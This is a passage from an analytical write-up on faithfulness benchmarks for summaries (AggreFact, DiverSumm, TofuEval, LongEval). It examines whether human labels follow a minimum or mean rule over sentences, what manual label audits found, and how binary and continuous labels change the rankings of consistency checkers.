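The mean can still fit better in such data, because averaging reduces the judge's errors. Suppose half the texts consist of two supported sentences and half of two unsupported ones. If the judge is wrong on 20% of sentences, a perfectly strict rater's labels will have a correlation of 0.73 with the mean and 0.63 with the minimum. That difference is nearly as large as the largest one on AggreFact-Other. The theorem's threshold for this benchmark doesn't rule out this effect, because it assumes that sentences in a text are independent.

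The maximum, which is 1 if at least one sentence is supported, also suggests that something is wrong with the minimum on AggreFact-Other. Zhang and colleagues describe the maximum as a consistently weaker fit, but on this benchmark it fits better than the minimum for all five judges. This is more likely because the judges reject fragments, which lowers the minimum but not the maximum, than because experts accept any answer with one correct sentence.

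In the other two benchmarks, people did judge summaries, but often not as wholes. The table shows what annotators originally provided.

| Benchmark | Ratings of whole summaries | Labels computed from smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 399 (SummEval) | 618 (sentences or marked spans) |
| DiverSumm | 180 (meetings and sets of news articles) | 293 (sentences), plus 90 chemistry summaries with detailed error annotations |

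In DiverSumm, a summary of a research paper or government report is labelled inconsistent if even one of its sentences is unsupported. The overall label was calculated after the rating, so a rater who noticed an unsupported sentence couldn't still label the whole summary consistent.

Even the 579 ratings of whole summaries were given on a graded scale, and the benchmark labels a summary faithful only if it gets a 5. A rater can therefore give a mostly correct summary partial credit with a 4, and the benchmark will still label it unfaithful. Forgiving errors would be a bigger problem if annotators had to answer yes or no for the whole summary, but few if any of the labels in this study came from such a question. Zhang and colleagues report correlations only for complete benchmarks, so we don't know whether the mean fits better for these 579 summaries.

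### Forgiving an error or missing it

The theorem also assumes that raters know exactly how many sentences are supported, so it doesn't cover a rater who tries to apply the strict rule but overlooks an error.

In the earlier example of three-sentence summaries, a strict rater might notice only half of the unsupported sentences. With a perfect judge, the rater's labels would then have a correlation of 0.67 with both the minimum and the mean. With a judge who is wrong on 10% of sentences, the correlation would be 0.42 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. This advantage for the mean is about as large as the largest one on AggreFact-CNN, even though the rater never knowingly accepts an error.

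It is plausible to assume that people miss half of the errors. In StorySumm, freelancers who judged every sentence separately still missed 25 of the 60 summaries known to be unfaithful.

Clearer instructions might stop people from forgiving errors, but people who overlook errors need more time, smaller units to judge or a second reader. To tell the two groups apart, researchers could ask the same people to judge each sentence and then the whole summary. A forgiving rater would reject a sentence and still accept the summary. Researchers could also compare summaries that have two errors in four sentences with summaries that have two errors in 20 sentences. Forgiving raters should accept the longer summaries more often, while raters who overlook errors should accept both about equally often if they read every sentence with the same care.

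### What the manual checks found

Zhang and colleagues also looked for errors in summaries labelled faithful. They called such a summary suspicious if all five judges rejected the same sentence in it. One of the researchers then checked the rejected sentences against the source.

| Benchmark | Suspicious share of texts labelled faithful | Texts checked | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
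|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 |

These checks are better evidence than the correlations because they identify actual errors. For example, annotators should have caught the error in a SummEval summary that says Barcelona are six points clear, when in the article the team's manager is six games away from winning the title.

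However, errors are rare where the labels come from people judging summaries. On AggreFact-CNN, only about 2% of the summaries labelled faithful were suspicious, and not all of those contained an error. The true share is probably higher, because all five judges had to reject a sentence before anyone looked at it. The researcher who checked these sentences couldn't see the judges' verdicts but could have guessed them, because only sentences that all five had rejected needed a label.

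Some of the confirmed errors are hardly claims. Three of the four DiverSumm examples that Zhang and colleagues list are boilerplate, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant". An annotator could ignore that sentence without overlooking a factual error. The Barcelona error may have a different explanation. AggreFact took its SummEval labels from SummaC, where the share of consistent summaries is higher than expected under the published rule. An expert may have scored that summary below 5, in which case the mistake arose in the conversion to a yes-or-no label.

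Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, checked the SummEval and QAGS labels used in *TRUE*. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each summary contained a hallucination. If either model disagreed with the label, two of the researchers could review it. They reviewed all 41 disputed CNN/DM summaries in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. The published percentages imply these results:

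| Dataset | Reviewed | Changed to inconsistent | Changed to consistent | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 41 | 16 | 6 | 19 |
| SummEval | 100 | 56 | 22 | 22 |

Most changes were from consistent to inconsistent, which fits the idea that annotators let errors pass. But 22 SummEval labels changed the other way, which suggests that the rule requiring three 5s also labels some consistent summaries as inconsistent. When both models disagreed with a label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 87% of cases for SummEval and 71% for QAGS.

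The reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding and used their own definitions of hallucination, so these figures probably overstate how often the original labels were wrong. The reviewers also didn't check labels that both models accepted.

In QAGS, the reviewers found errors in 16 of about 113 summaries labelled consistent, or 14%. If the other disputed SummEval labels resemble the first 100, the share in SummEval is about 10%. QAGS annotators judged one sentence at a time, so they could not excuse a bad sentence because the others were good. The summaries came from different models, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many errors go unmarked even when annotators judge each sentence separately. In QAGS, one annotator may have found some of the errors but been outvoted.

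### The same test inside sentences

Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on two datasets in which people had labelled individual summary sentences, TofuEval (4,903 sentences, from summaries of dialogues) and MSumBench (5,367 sentences). They now asked whether a person's verdict on a sentence depends on its worst claim or on the average of its claims. A language model split each sentence into about five small claims, and the five judges compared every claim with the source.

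The mean fitted better in all ten comparisons, by 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval and by 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench. The labels in both datasets come from people and apply to exactly the text that the software divided, so the main objections to HaluEval and AggreFact-Other don't apply.

But the researchers don't report how often the judges were wrong about these small claims, so it isn't clear whether the theorem's condition holds. Errors matter more with five claims than with three sentences. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims, it will reject at least one claim in 41% of fully supported sentences that contain five. The splitting model can also make mistakes, and a wrong name can affect several claims at once, which is another reason to prefer the mean.

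All five judges rejected the same claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had labelled faithful, and in 9.8% of those from MSumBench. The researchers checked ten of these rejected sentences from each dataset by hand and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. The judges were therefore wrong about 11 of the 20, even though they were unanimous. If the 20 sentences are typical, roughly 5% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an error that this method can find.

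Several confirmed cases look like oversights. One sentence refers to Resolution 20-0386 when the source has 21-0386. Another says a vote was unanimous, but the source reports only that "the ayes have it". A third mentions mass spectrometry, neuropeptides and three organs, none of which appear in the source. Most of that sentence is unsupported, so even a rater who averaged its claims should have rejected it.

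A summary labelled "consistent" can still contain unsupported sentences, even where the benchmark's rule is strict. The manual checks show this without relying on the theorem. The evidence that people knowingly forgive errors is much weaker. It rests mainly on mixed results for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm and on the claims within sentences, all of which could also come from missed errors or unreliable judges.

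### Binary and continuous labels for long summaries

A summary can also get a score instead of a yes-or-no label. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, compared the two options on four datasets of long documents. They gave each summary a yes-or-no label under the minimum rule and a continuous score under the mean rule, then used both to rank 11 automatic checkers.

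The yes-or-no label depends strongly on a summary's length. About 10% of the sentences in one part of DiverSumm contain an error. If errors were independent, a six-sentence summary of a research paper would have a 52% chance of being faithful, while a 15-sentence summary of a government report would have a 20% chance, even though its sentences were just as reliable.

One measure for the binary labels was how often a checker scores a faithful summary above an unfaithful one (the AUC). For the continuous labels, the measure was the correlation between the checker's scores and the human scores. The table shows how similar the resulting rankings of checkers were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

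| Dataset | Machine-written summaries | Similarity of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm (research papers and government reports) | 293 | 0.89 |
| Summaries of bills and medical articles | 200 | −0.18 |
| LongEval (from Krishna and colleagues) | 80 | −0.09 |
| UniSumEval (from Lee and colleagues) | 980 | 0.99 |

On two datasets, the choice of label barely changed the ranking of checkers, but on the others the two rankings were unrelated. In LongEval, InFusE had the highest AUC of the 11 checkers and the lowest correlation. The published scores imply that only five of the 80 LongEval summaries were entirely faithful, so the AUC depends on how a checker scores those five. The continuous labels also reflect differences among the other 75, such as between a summary with one unsupported clause and one with ten.

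Zhong and Litman recommend continuous labels for long summaries, unless most of the sentences in a dataset are unfaithful. Their results show that the choice of label changes how the checkers rank, but not which ranking is better. To show that continuous labels are better, they would need an independent measure of which checkers are most useful.

The comparison also puts the binary labels at a disadvantage. The researchers averaged each checker's sentence scores to get a summary score, then used a cut-off of 0.5 to turn that score into a yes or no. A checker could therefore reject seven of 15 sentences and still pass the summary, while the human label would fail it for one. This helps explain why GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on DiverSumm was 75% for sentences but only 53% for summaries, barely better than guessing. Failing a summary whenever GPT-4o rejected any of its sentences would have been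 a fairer test.

Continuous labels also have problems when summaries are good. On the UniSumEval summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, 10 of the 11 checkers had no significant correlation with the human scores. Gemini, the other checker, had a correlation of only 0.14. If nearly all summaries score close to 100%, the scores vary little, and a few annotator mistakes can hide the differences a checker is meant to predict.

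A benchmark that publishes its verdict on each sentence lets users calculate either label. SummEval's ratings don't allow this, because a score of 4 doesn't show which sentence the expert objected to.
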